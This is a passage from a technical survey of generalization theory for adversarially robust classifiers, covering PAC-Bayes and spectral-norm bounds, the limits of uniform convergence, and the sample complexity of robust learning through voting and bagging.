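$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-0.14/0.5\big)\approx0.027.$$

By the same argument that proves the smoothing radius, a perturbation of length 0.14 can then raise the rate to 5% at most.

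With these settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images, using 2,000 network runs per image. The faster test approved 56.11% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label, and had an error rate of 2.29%. Using the full certificate only for images that the faster test rejected raised the approved share to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Mustafa and colleagues in two ways. It covers only whether the prediction changes, so a wrong but stable prediction does not count as an error. It also holds on average over possible held-out sets, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the particular data used. With an unlucky held-out set, the rate of false approvals can exceed 5%.

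## Can a bound cover a single trained network?

The non-vacuous worst-case bounds for neural networks apply to networks with random weights, but most networks in use have fixed weights, set by training. A guarantee about the average over many random settings is of limited use for such a network, because the setting in use might be worse than the average. The proof of a bound for fixed weights still uses random weights as an intermediate step, because a posterior on one exact setting has infinite KL divergence from the prior.

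### From random weights to fixed weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, worked this out for ordinary risk. Let $F_w(x)_j$ be the score that a network with weights $w$ gives to class $j$. Its margin on a labelled input is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

$$M_w(x,y)=F_w(x)_y-\max_{j\neq y}F_w(x)_j.$$

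The network errs when the margin is zero or negative. Now add random noise $u$ to the weights, and suppose that with probability at least one half the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$, whatever the input. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, every such $w$ satisfies

$$R(F_w)\le \hat L_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

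Here $\hat L_\gamma(w)$ is the share of training examples on which the fixed network's margin is at most $\gamma$. The KL divergence compares the distribution of the noisy weights with the prior $P$.

The proof keeps only the noisy networks whose scores all stay within $\gamma/4$ of the fixed network's scores. A margin is a difference of two scores, so it changes by less than $\gamma/2$. If the fixed network errs on a new input, each of these noisy networks therefore has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on that input. The usual PAC-Bayes theorem bounds how often the noisy networks have such small margins on new data, given how often they do on the training data. Whenever a noisy network's margin on a training example is at most $\gamma/2$, the fixed network's margin is below $\gamma$. The discarded noisy networks have at most half of the probability, so removing them changes the KL divergence to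 at most twice its original value plus 2, which the constants in the bound account for.

A guarantee for fixed weights therefore also counts a training example as an error if the network classifies it correctly by a margin of $\gamma$ or less.

### The product of spectral norms

The noise has to be weak enough to leave the scores nearly unchanged, but strong noise keeps the KL divergence low. To find the strongest noise allowed, Neyshabur and colleagues consider a ReLU network with $d$ layers, weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and inputs of length at most $C$. Let $\|W_i\|$ be the spectral norm of layer $i$. If the noise $U_i$ in each layer has a spectral norm of at most $\|W_i\|/d$, the vector of scores moves by at most

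$$e\,C\,\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\ \sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}.$$

The product appears because noise in one layer causes an error that every later layer can stretch. The noise can also increase how much each layer stretches its input, by a factor of up to $1+1/d$, and $d$ such factors multiply to at most $e$.

The proof then uses Gaussian noise of the largest permitted width $\sigma$ and a prior of the same width centred at zero, so the KL divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A larger product of spectral norms requires a smaller $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ depends on the learned weights and the prior must not, the proof fixes a grid of widths in advance and applies a union bound. With at most $k$ neurons per layer, the result is

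$$R(F_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^2d^2k\ln(dk)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(dm/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\right),\qquad \Phi(w)=\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|^2\ \sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The quantity $\Phi(w)$ is called the spectral complexity.

At a fixed margin, doubling every spectral norm in a 19-layer network multiplies the main term by $2^{19}$, or about 524,000. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network also scales up its margins, so the product of the spectral norms matters only relative to the margin.

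The bound is large even in a favourable case. Suppose that every weight matrix has rank one, so that its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, and that $C$ times the product of the spectral norms equals $\gamma$, which is about the lowest value that allows any example to have margin $\gamma$. For five layers of 1,024 neurons, the constants in the proof give a KL divergence of about 1.1 billion. The bound is then above 500 with 60,000 training examples, and it would take about 18 billion examples to bring it below 1.

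Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds Dziugaite and Roy computed for random weights are much tighter than their own. Their bound improves on one that counts parameters only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as many similar neurons. Their main contribution is a simpler proof. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky reached a similar bound in the same year by a more complicated argument, and the revised version of that bound is strictly better than the one from Neyshabur and colleagues.

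### An adversary who adapts to the weights

With an adversary, changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation. One then has to compare the noisy and original networks, each on its own adversarial input. These inputs can be up to $2b$ apart even if the weights hardly move.

Farnia and colleagues bounded this difference for three attacks: the one-step fast gradient method, the multi-step projected gradient method, and Wasserstein risk minimization. The last replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation.

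All three depend on gradients, which cause trouble when they are short. If a gradient has length 0.001, a change of the same size can reverse its direction and send the attack the opposite way. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient has length at least $\kappa$ at every point within $b$ of any possible input. They also require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. For the fast gradient method, their bound resembles the one above, with $C+b$ in place of $C$ and the product of spectral norms multiplied by

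$$1+\frac b\kappa\,\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|\ \sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|.$$

This factor goes to infinity as $\kappa$ approaches zero. Farnia and colleagues measured gradient lengths on training images and found the assumption plausible for networks with limited spectral norms, but these measurements cannot cover every point near every possible input. The theorem also bounds the error only under the named attack. The experiments on catastrophic overfitting showed that a network can withstand a one-step attack and still fail against a ten-step one.

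Xiao and colleagues removed these assumptions and covered every perturbation in $B$. They compare worst-case margins instead of scores. Let

$$M^{\text{rob}}_w(x,y)=\min_{\epsilon\in B}M_w(x+\epsilon,y).$$

For any two weight settings $w$ and $w'$,

$$\big|M^{\text{rob}}_w(x,y)-M^{\text{rob}}_{w'}(x,y)\big|\le\max_{\epsilon\in B}\big|M_w(x+\epsilon,y)-M_{w'}(x+\epsilon,y)\big|.$$

To see why, call the right-hand side $\Delta$ and let $\epsilon'$ be the worst perturbation for $w'$. The worst-case margin of $w$ is at most its margin at $\epsilon'$, which is at most $M^{\text{rob}}_{w'}(x,y)+\Delta$. Swapping $w$ and $w'$ gives the reverse inequality.

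Suppose the adversary has only two perturbations. Their margins are 0.30 and 0.32 under $w$, and 0.33 and 0.29 under $w'$. The worst perturbation switches from the first to the second, but the worst-case margin falls only from 0.30 to 0.29, while the margin at each perturbation changes by 0.03. This is true however far apart the two perturbations are.

The earlier limit on score changes now applies at every perturbed input, whose length is at most $C+b$. With $\hat L^{\text{rob}}_\gamma(w)$ for the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is at most $\gamma$, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ satisfies

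$$R_{\text{rob}}(F_w)\le\hat L^{\text{rob}}_\gamma(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(C+b)^2d^2k\ln(dk)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(dm/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

This form of the bound applies to the $\ell_2$ norm. Xiao and colleagues extend it to other norms, to any perturbation set of limited size, and to simple residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input.

The adversary's radius enters the complexity term only through $C+b$. With colour values between 0 and 1, raising the radius from 0 to 8/255 in the maximum norm increases this factor by about 3%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the additional terms in earlier robust bounds came from the proofs and do not explain why adversarially trained networks generalize worse. They suspect that the weights are the cause, because adversarially trained networks have much larger spectral complexity.

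### The computed values are vacuous

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the bounds for the VGG-19 networks whose generalization gaps they had measured:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, bound on the ordinary gap | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Adversarial training, bound on the robust gap | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

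All six values are vacuous. The main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so with the same weights and margins, the robust CIFAR-10 bound would need about $3.6\times10^{21}$ times as many images to reach 1. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call finding smaller norm-based bounds an open problem, with or without an adversary. They list no values for Farnia and colleagues' bound.

Even with a small complexity term, a certificate would require a proof, for each training image not counted as an error, that no permitted perturbation reduces the margin to $\gamma$.

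Both the bounds and the measured gaps rise with adversarial training on all three data sets, but by very different amounts. On MNIST the gap grew 8.6-fold and the bound 2.4-fold, while on CIFAR-100 the gap grew 3.3-fold and the bound 49-fold. These three comparisons are weak evidence that spectral complexity causes the larger gap, especially since a higher upper bound on the gap doesn't imply a larger gap.

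### The limits of uniform convergence

Viallard and colleagues classify the result of Farnia and colleagues as a uniform-convergence bound, although its proof uses PAC-Bayes theory. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every model in a class at once. The label fits because the prior and posterior appear only in the proof. The bound itself applies to every fixed setting of the weights, with a penalty that depends on their norms. The bound of Xiao and colleagues has the same form.

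Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that such bounds, besides being large, can grow as training data is added. They trained five-layer networks on $m$ MNIST images, for several values of $m$, and stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$. The bounds of Neyshabur et al. and Bartlett et al. rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, because the learned weights had larger norms when there was more data. At these rates, using 16 times as many images cuts the test error by 70% and raises the bounds more than sixfold. These networks were trained with a batch size of 1, and the bounds scaled better with larger batches.

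Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no uniform-convergence bound can work, even if the class contains only models that training produces. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that determine the label and $D$ coordinates of random noise, where $D$ is much larger than $m$. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step for each training example. The margin is the label, −1 or +1, times the score. The informative coordinates contribute 4 to the margin of every input. The noise weights are a sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, so the noise adds about 32 to the margin of a training input and almost nothing to the margin of a new one. Training inputs therefore have margins near 36 and new inputs near 4, so the classifier is nearly always right on both.

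Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the margins to about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. The reversed data set is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of all possible data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, so it cannot exclude each classifier's own reversed data set. The bound must therefore allow for a classifier that is wrong on the whole sample and right on almost all new data. If the test error is at most 1%, the bound is at least 0.99.

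Nagarajan and Kolter's proof concerns two-sided bounds on the difference between training and true error. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually one-sided, but they show that these bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. A classifier with its noise weights set to zero would have a good bound, but no argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. They suggest that strong bounds for compressed or randomized networks may also work by suppressing the part of the weights that stores noise. If so, replacing random weights with fixed ones removes the suppression that made the bound small.

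The example gives a different result for robust risk, which Nagarajan and Kolter do not consider. The classifier's weight vector has length about $6\sqrt m$, so a perturbation of length $2/\sqrt m$ can lower any margin by 12. The training inputs still have margins of 24, but nearly all new inputs are misclassified. For $m=10{,}000$, this perturbation has length 0.02, while the inputs have length about 5.7. The robust generalization gap is close to 1, so a bound near 1 is accurate. The memorized noise is harmless on unperturbed inputs, but the adversary can exploit it, much as Lee and Chung suppose for hard images in adversarial training. The example therefore does not show that uniform convergence fails to explain robust generalization.

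Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure for ordinary risk in a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even though its error on random new points kept falling as the training set grew.

They do not rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. They are also consistent with the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

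### Tighter norm-based bounds in 2026

In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the looseness to noise with the same width in every direction. Some changes to a trained network's weights affect the scores strongly, and others hardly affect them. Yi and colleagues describe these differences with a sensitivity matrix, then look for the noise distribution with the lowest KL divergence among those that keep the scores stable.

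Suppose the weights have squared length 10 and only one direction affects the scores, where the noise may have a standard deviation of at most 0.01. If the prior and the noise both have this standard deviation in every direction, the KL divergence is $10/(2\cdot0.0001)=50{,}000$. If the prior instead has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the posterior has 0.01 in the sensitive direction and 1 in the others, the KL divergence is about 9. The reduction would be much smaller for real networks, which have many sensitive directions. Yi and colleagues derive several earlier bounds as special cases and obtain tighter ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks, all for ordinary risk.

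*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* combines this method with the worst-case margin argument of Xiao and colleagues. The adversary may slightly change every node's features and redraw the connections between nodes. With $K$ classes, the network outputs only $K$ scores, so at any input at most $K$ directions in each layer's weights affect the scores to first order. The resulting bound replaces the hidden width in earlier bounds with the number of classes.

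For 512 hidden neurons and ten classes, this change would reduce the main term about sevenfold. A reduction of that size would still leave Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 value above 8 billion.

### Vacuous bounds as guides to training

A bound far above 1 may still identify something worth penalizing. Farnia and colleagues used theirs to justify spectral normalization, which scales down a layer's weights whenever their spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. They tested it on 42 combinations of data set, network and training method. Some of the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy measured under the attack used in training, are:

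| Network and attack | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, normalized | Test accuracy, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no attack | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AlexNet, projected gradient, $\ell_2$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| AlexNet, projected gradient, maximum norm | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Inception, projected gradient, $\ell_2$ | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
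| ResNet, projected gradient, $\ell_2$ | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Test accuracy did not fall in any of the 42 combinations, partly because Farnia and colleagues chose the limit on validation images and could choose no limit at all. For AlexNet under the $\ell_2$ attack, spectral normalization increased training time by only 5%. Validation accuracy was 0.60 with spectral normalization, compared with 0.55 with weight decay, 0.54 with batch normalization and 0.52 with dropout. Farnia and colleagues tuned the limit for spectral normalization but report only one setting each for weight decay and dropout, which somewhat favours spectral normalization.

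Another of their experiments indicates that the spectral norm itself matters. They compared their method with an older one that normalizes a convolution's small filter instead of the whole operation the filter performs. With a nominal limit of 1.60, the older method left the two convolutional layers with true spectral norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and its validation accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.60 for theirs. Here too, they had tuned the limit for their own method.

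The bound poorly predicts how much a network will improve. For AlexNet, normalization tightened the bounds for the two gradient attacks by a factor of about 100,000, while test accuracy rose by around ten percentage points. In ordinary training, it tightened the bound by a factor of about 100, but neither training nor test accuracy changed. Making the bound as small as possible is also a mistake, because a very low limit on the spectral norms prevents the network from fitting the data.

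*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives a different penalty from the same theory. Earlier proofs treat the random weights as independent. *S2O* allows correlations, and its robust bound becomes tighter when certain norms of the correlation matrix are smaller. The method estimates these correlations from the neurons' outputs and penalizes them during adversarial training. In the paper's experiments, the penalty improved robustness alone and combined with other forms of adversarial training, including on vision transformers. This improvement supports the penalty, but it is weaker evidence for the theory, because discouraging neurons from duplicating one another could help for other reasons.

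### Vacuous bounds as explanations

Xu and Zhang use a PAC-Bayes bound to explain how robust overfitting develops. They object that most robust bounds describe a network at one moment, whereas robust overfitting is a change over time. Training uses random batches of images, so repeated runs from the same point would scatter the weights around a mean. Xu and Zhang treat this scatter as a Gaussian posterior and work out how its mean and covariance $\Sigma$ change from step to step. Their bound on the average worst-case loss contains the term

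$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the training loss's curvatures and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The term is large when the weights scatter widely in directions where the loss curves sharply.

When the learning rate drops, the scatter shrinks quickly and the term falls, which matches the brief improvement in robust test error. Curvature then keeps rising and raises the term again. For example, a direction with curvature 100 and variance 0.001 contributes 0.05, and a fourfold increase in curvature raises this to 0.2. Xu and Zhang estimated the curvatures and the gradient noise in each epoch and found this pattern in training runs.

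The same analysis offers an explanation for why adversarial weight perturbation works. This method trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights as well as to its inputs. According to Xu and Zhang, it reduces the robust generalization gap by suppressing the largest curvatures, but it may penalize them so heavily that the network fits the data less well. This suggests a possible improvement to the training method, which can be tested whether or not the bound is below 1.

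The explanation still relies on approximations. Xu and Zhang assume that the scatter is Gaussian and that the loss is roughly quadratic near the current weights, and they use an attack to approximate the worst case. Narrower scatter also increases the KL divergence, so the whole bound need not rise and fall with the curvature term. The posterior describes the networks that training could have produced, so even a tight bound of this kind would limit only their average loss, not the loss of the one network that training returns.

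## How many examples does robust learning need?

The bounds for neural networks evaluate a model after training. One can also evaluate a learning rule in advance by asking how many examples it needs. The sample complexity of robust learning is the smallest number of examples $m$ with which some rule finds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose robust risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in a given class. Some results give a number that is enough for every data distribution $D$, while others apply to one family of distributions, which is why some papers conclude that robustness needs more data and others that it does not.

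### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way. For example, the rules on a line that answer +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to the left have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never give +1 to the left one and −1 to the right one. Linear classifiers on $k$ input values have VC dimension $k+1$.

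Without an adversary, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, a number of examples proportional to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ is enough. Otherwise, the denominator becomes $\varepsilon^2$. Picking the classifier with the fewest training errors comes within a logarithmic factor of these rates.

Rademacher complexity measures a class on the data at hand. Let $s_1,\dots,s_m$ be random signs, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let $\ell_h$ be the loss of model $h$. Then

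$$\mathfrak R=\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{h}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,\ell_h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

The complexity is high if, for most draws of the signs, some model has large losses where the sign is positive and small ones where it is negative. A class with a single model has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers has complexity ½. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use the standard theorem that, for losses between 0 and 1, every model in the class satisfies with probability at least $1-\delta$

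$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+2\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only 0.018, so the bound depends mostly on $\mathfrak R$. The theorem also holds for robust risk if $\ell_h$ is the worst-case loss. The remaining question is how much the adversary raises the complexity.

### Linear classifiers and the input dimension

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst case has a formula. An adversary who may change every input value by up to $b$ can lower the score of the correct class by exactly $b\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, used this to bound the complexity of the worst-case scores. If the inputs have length at most $C$, the weights have length at most $M_2$, and their absolute values sum to at most $M_1$, it is at most

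$$\frac{C M_2}{\sqrt m}+\frac{b M_1}{2\sqrt m}.$$

The adversary adds only the second term, which shrinks with $m$ as fast as the first. Khim and Loh concluded that perturbations have a fairly limited effect on generalization.

Yin and colleagues were less optimistic because $M_1$ can depend on the input dimension $k$. If only the length of the weight vector is limited, the sum of its absolute values can be $\sqrt k$ times that length. They proved that the robust complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one, and that it must grow with some power of $k$ unless the class limits $\|w\|_1$. In their experiments, the robust generalization gap increased with the dimension, and penalizing the absolute weights could reduce robust test error.

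For images, the dimension matters less than this suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt k\approx55$, and with $b=8/255$ the second numerator can reach $1.74M_2$. But if colour values lie between 0 and 1, the length of an image can also reach 55. With $C=55$, the adversary's term is less than 2% of the other term. The dimension matters more when inputs have small length, for example when most of their values are zero.

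VC theory gives a similar result for linear classifiers. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) reports a result of Cullina et al. that the adversary does not increase their VC dimension. Yin and colleagues point out that this does not explain the large robust gaps seen in practice.

For neural networks, both early papers replaced the worst-case loss with a larger one that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh let the adversary choose a different perturbation for every path through the network. Yin and colleagues used a relaxation from the certification literature, which restricted their analysis to networks with one hidden layer. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) correctly notes that bounds on a substitute loss cannot bound the robust generalization gap. They still bound the robust risk, since the substitute is never smaller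 than the worst-case loss, but the substitute may already be large on the training data, which would make the bound weak.

### A distribution on which robustness costs more

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a case where the adversary makes a large difference to how many examples are needed. The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise in each of its $k$ coordinates. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt k$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation of the noise is a small constant times $k^{1/4}$, which in high dimensions is much larger than the entries of $\theta$.

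A single example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weight vector $w$. On a new input, the small agreements in the $k$ coordinates add up to a score of about $k$, while most of the noise cancels.

An adversary with radius $b$ can lower that score by $b\|w\|_1$. After one example, the entries of $w$ are mostly noise of size $k^{1/4}$, so the reduction is roughly $b k^{5/4}$, which exceeds $k$ in high dimensions unless $b$ is tiny. Averaging $m$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt m$, so the reduction falls below $k$ once $m$ exceeds about $b^2\sqrt k$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples, up to a constant, is sufficient for radii up to ¼.

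They also proved that no learning rule can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $b^2\sqrt k/\log k$ examples, the expected robust error of any rule is almost ½, as bad as always giving the same answer. In the proof, they draw $\theta$ at random. The estimate of $\theta$ from the training data then has only small entries, so the adversary can subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, whatever the classifier. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training data.

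The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends strongly on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is −1 or +1 and matches the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes all changes smaller than 1, and it learns robustly from a single example.

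MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

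### Where every single model fails

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) studied robust learning over all distributions in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. A learning rule is proper if it always returns a member of the hypothesis class, and improper if it may return something else, such as a vote among its members. Proper rules are enough when there is no adversary, but with an adversary they can fail even on a class of VC dimension 1.

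For 100 training examples, their construction uses 300 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, all with the correct label +1. The class contains one classifier for each choice of 100 of these inputs, which are that classifier's weak inputs. In the perturbation set of each weak input, the classifier labels one point −1, and no other classifier labels that point −1. It labels every other point +1, including all 300 unperturbed inputs.

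No two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If the same classifier labels both −1, every other classifier labels both +1. If different classifiers label them −1, no classifier labels both −1. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1.

If the target classifier is chosen at random and $D$ draws uniformly from the 200 inputs on which it is robust, the target has zero robust risk. A learner that sees 100 examples can find a classifier that is robust on all of them and therefore has zero empirical robust risk. But at least 100 of the 200 inputs remain unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the 100 inputs that $D$ never produces. On average, $D$ produces at least 50 of the returned classifier's 100 weak inputs, so the classifier's expected robust risk is at least 50/200, or 25%.

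More examples do not help in general, because the construction works for any $m$, using $3m$ inputs. Montasser and colleagues combined these constructions into one class of VC dimension 1 that no proper rule can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

A majority vote of any three different classifiers has zero robust risk. At most one of them labels any given point −1, so the majority predicts the correct label, +1, everywhere.

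### A vote for every class

Montasser and colleagues proved that a suitable vote exists for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. They build it by boosting, which adds voters one at a time and gives more weight to the perturbed copies of training examples that earlier voters got wrong. For any weighting of these copies, some robust empirical risk minimizer, fitted to a small subset of the training data, errs on less than a third of the weight. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the voters are right on any given perturbation of any training example.

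The next step randomly selects a few voters whose majority is still correct on all these perturbations. A small number of training examples then determines the whole vote. The vote must also do well on new inputs, because it is correct on all the training examples not used to build it.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$ examples if the class contains a perfect robust classifier. The dual VC dimension $d^*$ is the VC dimension after inputs and classifiers swap roles. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible pattern of answers is produced by some input. For linear classifiers $d^*$ is proportional to $d$, but for other classes it can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. With $d=10$ that is 2,047, so the bound could be about two thousand times the ordinary one.

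A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust. One training example is then enough to choose between the two constant classifiers, even if the class contains every possible classifier.

### Bagging removes the extra cost

Montasser's August 2026 theorem on votes of resampled minimizers removes the factor $d^*$, so the number of examples needed is linear in $d$ if the class contains a perfect robust classifier. The method, bagging, repeatedly picks a random length $t$ between $m/4$ and $m-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$, and fits a robust empirical risk minimizer to them. The final classifier is the majority vote of these minimizers.

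Let $h_S$ be the minimizer fitted to a random sample $S$. The proof bounds

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\epsilon\in B}\ \Pr_S\big[h_S(x+\epsilon)\ne y\big],$$

which is small if no single perturbation fools many of the minimizers. Up to a logarithmic factor, this quantity is at most proportional to $d/m$. The average robust risk of one minimizer has the maximum inside the average over $S$, so each minimizer faces its own worst perturbation. That average does not shrink to zero in general, as the class of VC dimension 1 demonstrates.

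PAC-Bayes theory also gives guarantees for majority votes, but by a different argument. For their bound on the averaged-max risk, Viallard and colleagues moved the maximum inside the average over voters, which loosens the bound when voters have different weaknesses. Bounding a vote's robust risk by twice the average robust risk of its voters is loose for the same reason. In the example with 300 inputs, an average of 25% would give a bound of 50% for a vote that never errs. Montasser's proof keeps the maximum outside the average, so different weaknesses don't loosen its bound. But it relies on the VC dimension of the class, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound uses a prior and the losses measured on the training data.

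Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same rate a month later and extended it to classes without a perfect robust classifier. Let $R^*$ be the lowest robust risk in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their vote has a robust risk of at most

$$R^*+K\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

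where $K$ is a constant that does not depend on the class, the perturbation set or the distribution. If $(d+\log(1/\delta))/m$ is 0.01, the excess over $R^*$ is at most $0.01K$ when $R^*=0$ and about $0.065K$ when $R^*=0.3$. Montasser's result for the case without a perfect classifier has an additional factor of $\log^2 m$ under the square root.

This theorem includes the case where the adversary cannot change anything. That case is ordinary learning, which has matching lower bounds, so no learning rule can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor for every perturbation set. In this worst-case sense, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

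### Why the vote makes at most 60d errors

In its exact form, Hanneke and Shaeiri's binomial bagging fits a robust empirical risk minimizer to each of the $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ examples and takes a majority vote. The central step of the proof is short when some classifier in the class is robustly correct on all $m$ examples.

For each of the $m$ examples, we build the vote from the other $m-1$ and check whether it misclassifies any perturbation of the example left out. If it does, we call that example a failure, and we let $q$ be the number of failures. The claim is that $q\le 60d$, however large $m$ is. For each failed example $i$, we fix one perturbed input $z_i$ on which the vote built without example $i$ is wrong.

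1. Half of all subsets omit example $i$, and they are exactly the subsets behind the vote that fails. At least half of their minimizers are wrong at $z_i$, so at least a quarter of all $2^m$ minimizers are.
2. An average minimizer is therefore wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ chosen points. Since none can be wrong on more than $q$, at least one sixteenth of the minimizers must be wrong on $q/5$ or more. If a smaller share were, the average would be below $q/4$.
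3. The VC dimension limits how many patterns of right and wrong answers the class can produce on the $q$ points. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most $(eq/d)^d$ of them when $q\ge d$, instead of $2^q$. At least one pattern with $q/5$ or more errors must therefore come from at least $2^m/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ subsets.
4. A minimizer fitted to a subset that contains example $i$ is right on all its perturbations, including $z_i$. All subsets that produce this pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do.

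Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$, and the right side only polynomially. At $q=60d$ the left side is $4096^d$, while the right side is $16\cdot163^d$, which is smaller for every $d\ge1$. The difference only increases beyond that point, so $q$ cannot exceed $60d$.

The vote is built without the removed example, so testing it on that example is equivalent to testing it on a fresh draw from $D$. The expected robust risk of a vote built from $m-1$ examples is therefore at most $60d/m$. To get a high-probability guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri build votes from the first $t$ examples for many values of $t$ and combine them by majority vote.

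When no classifier in the class is perfect, the argument changes because a minimizer may err on examples it was fitted to. Hanneke and Shaeiri still use the share of minimizers that answer +1 as a score, but they choose the threshold for a positive answer with a separate third of the data instead of fixing it at one half.

### How many models must vote?

Fitting $2^m$ minimizers is infeasible, but a random selection of subsets can replace the full set. Montasser's version uses a number of minimizers proportional to $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$, all of which can be fitted in parallel. Boosting must run sequentially, and the 2019 method needed up to about $m^d$ calls to the minimizer.

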